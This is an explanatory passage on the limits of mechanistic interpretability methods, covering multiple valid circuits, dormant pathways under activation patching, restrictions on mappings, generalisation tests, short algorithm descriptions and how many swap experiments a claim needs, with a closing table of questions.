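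These counts overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because apart from a little noise it has only four possible inputs and two possible answers. A network that adds modulo 113 has 12,769 problems and 113 possible answers, so a wrong account has many more chances to fail. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The most serious finding is that both candidate algorithms passed, because it means a perfect score for one algorithm does not rule out another.

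Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results, and physicists use both. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept several explanations of it. But successful prediction and control are not enough to show that a network adds like a clock rather than in some other way.

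### A swap through an unused pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway the network does not otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing a network's activity along a chosen direction can activate what they call a dormant parallel pathway.

For example, suppose a network has to output the number it receives, and has three neurons:

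- Neuron A holds the number, and the output copies it.
- Neuron B also holds the number, but nothing reads it.
- Neuron C is 0 for every real input, but if it were active, the output would rise by twice its value.

A researcher who overlooks A might patch the direction that weights B and C equally. If the network receives 1 and the patch comes from a run with 5, B differs by 4 between the runs and C doesn't differ, but the patch splits the difference and raises both neurons by 2. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The same thing happens with any two numbers, so the direction passes every swap test even though the network doesn't use B or C to produce its answers.

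Patching the neurons one at a time reveals the mistake. Replacing B changes nothing because nothing downstream uses it, and replacing C changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues conclude that it takes further evidence to show that a network uses the direction, not that patching directions is useless. Wu and colleagues replied, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that researchers can still use such a direction to predict and control the output. That is true, but the direction would still be a poor guide to how the network works when nobody intervenes.

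### Restricting the mapping

The simplest reply to the unrestricted-mapping theorem is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. One justification is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily read information available as a weighted sum in the previous layer. Some evidence also supports this restriction. In the task with pairs of objects, earlier researchers could not match the algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but allowing a rotation made a match possible. In the experiment with names, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked how well the model itself did the task.

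Numbers represented as points on a circle fit the restriction because each point's two coordinates are weighted sums of the neurons' activities, even though its angle is not. A rotation can therefore isolate the plane that contains the circle.

Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear mappings are more trustworthy, but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these had learned part of the task. A rule that allows only linear mappings would also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store several symbols along the same directions and separate them by size, though nobody has yet found a non-linear variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model.

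### Explaining new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that a loose enough definition makes computation trivial. They reply that a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm explaining anything. An explanation should also predict what happens in cases not used to find the mapping.

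One example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the description "the child compares the pairs" was too general. Similarly, an account of how a language model checks whether a price lies between two others should still hold when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

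In the experiment with names, the flexible mappings worked on new sentences but failed when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing them only on new sentences with the same names was therefore too easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and say that the mappings were strikingly difficult to learn. That fits the algorithm that copies the first object, but not the sentence task, where the mappings reached 100%.

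This reply is more convincing than a ban on non-linear mappings because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information. But it makes the verdict depend on which new cases we care about. Researchers can check every problem in addition modulo 113, so an account has to generalise to something else, such as swaps that weren't used to fit it. Feucht and colleagues found this kind of evidence when swapping in Llama's activity from 6 + 8 led it to answer a month question with February.

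### Algorithms as short descriptions

A complete list of a network's weights can be used to predict the result of every new case and every swap, but it wouldn't count as an explanation. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, proposes that an informative algorithm must be much shorter than the program it describes. Specifically, the ratio of the algorithm's maximum allowed length to the program's length must approach zero as the program grows.

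Few programs have a description much shorter than the program itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, but only about 2⁵¹ descriptions of 50 bits or fewer. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, at most one program in about 560 trillion has a description half its length or shorter. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect an arbitrary setting of a network's weights to have a short algorithm. Trained networks are not arbitrary, so they may still have one, and finding it would be informative because most programs have none.

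In the network that adds modulo 113, the MLP layer alone has about 131,000 weights. The Clock formula is much shorter, with only a modulus, five frequencies, five strengths and a line of trigonometry. But it is shorter partly because it leaves out how the neurons multiply, so being short is a reason to prefer a description only if it is also accurate.

The same standard suggests answering the unrestricted-mapping theorem by counting the length of the mapping too. A short algorithm that needs a large neural network to connect it to the model is not a short description of the model. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Sutter and colleagues point out that those researchers never settled it.

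Seiller also shows that two algorithms can both describe the same program, since one can be a more specific way of carrying out the other. Any program that adds and then subtracts 12 until the result is small enough also fits the description "add, then take the remainder", but other programs that fit it find the remainder differently. In the same way, the clock and the pizza could fit a single template and still differ in their steps.

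### What a finite number of swaps can establish

Large models have too many inputs for anyone to try every swap. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out when a limited number of experiments can establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Their central quantity is an information distance, which measures how much an average experiment helps to distinguish the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim would be false. If the distance is zero, no amount of data from such experiments can establish the claim.

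Suppose we claim that swapping a certain group of neurons gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, its information distance from 90%, the closest rate at which the claim is false, is about 0.0167. With a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, the average number of swaps needed is at least ln 20 divided by this distance, or about 180. If the true rate is 91%, the distance is only 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200, so a gap one fifth as large requires about 29 times as many swaps.

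Checking only whether the measured success rate exceeds the threshold can lead to accepting false claims. He and colleagues examined this in language models, using claims whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The check accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still accepted them 16% of the time with 2,000.

They also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each network has six hidden units and gets every sequence right. To find which units track whether the count is odd, the researchers let a network read three symbols, replaced the activity of some units with their activity after three other symbols, and then had the network read the rest of the sequence. For example, a network that reads 101 and then 010 should answer "odd", because it has read three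 1s. If the replaced units track whether the count is odd, giving them their activity after 100 before the network reads 010 should change the answer to "even".

The circuit size is the smallest number of units whose replacement works more than 90% of the time. It was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So networks with perfect accuracy can differ in how many units carry the count. This alone doesn't show that they use different algorithms, since all 30 could keep the same odd-or-even record but spread it over different numbers of units. The circuit size also depends on the threshold, so two networks with almost the same success rates can have different circuit sizes.

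To show that the smallest sufficient circuit has three components, researchers must find one group of three that works and rule out every smaller group. The second step takes much more evidence. In language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, ruling out all single attention heads took about 1,000 swaps, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. With this method, He and colleagues established that, of three models from one family that were all at least 99.9% accurate at recalling facts, one needs exactly two heads and the other two need exactly three.

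### Questions for an analogy

A successful experiment can still support a broader conclusion than it should. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to list the places where this happens. They start from the warning that every result depends partly on the method of measurement, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern across a whole layer, as a hypothesis.
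2. Separate the information a network contains from the information it uses.
3. Separate the finding that a component matters from an account of what it does.
4. Separate the roles of the components from the way they depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and reconsider the original choice of what to study.

Songbirds illustrate the third principle. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss had disturbed other regions that could eventually function without it. Later components in language models also partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, so the size of the damage does not directly measure what the head does.

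For a comparison between a network and a taught method, these standards lead to the following questions.

| Question | Result that motivates it |
|---|---|
| Does the network use the structure that resembles the method? | GPT-2 arranges the months in a circle but answers month questions about as badly as guessing would. |
| Would a rival method predict a different result? | The interventions that supported the coset account had the same effects modulo 53, where that account can't apply. |
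| Does the network take the step, or does the mapping? | Sutter and colleagues matched untrained language models to an algorithm on every swap. |
| Does the account hold for cases that nobody used to fit it? | The same mappings failed on new names. |
| Does the intervention use a pathway that is normally active? | Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can work through a dormant one. |
| Do the parts depend on each other as the method requires? | Two-layer addition networks compute a carry but do not work from right to left. |
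| Do other accounts pass the same tests? | Méloux and colleagues found perfect mappings for both candidate algorithms in one XOR network. |
| Is the account much shorter than the network, even with its mapping? | By Seiller's argument, hardly any large programs have a short description, so finding one is informative. |
| Does the claim concern the algorithm or the neurons that carry it out? | He and colleagues found circuits of two, three and four units in equally accurate networks. |
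| Were there enough swaps to support the claim? | A measured success rate from 100 prompts often supported claims that were slightly false. |
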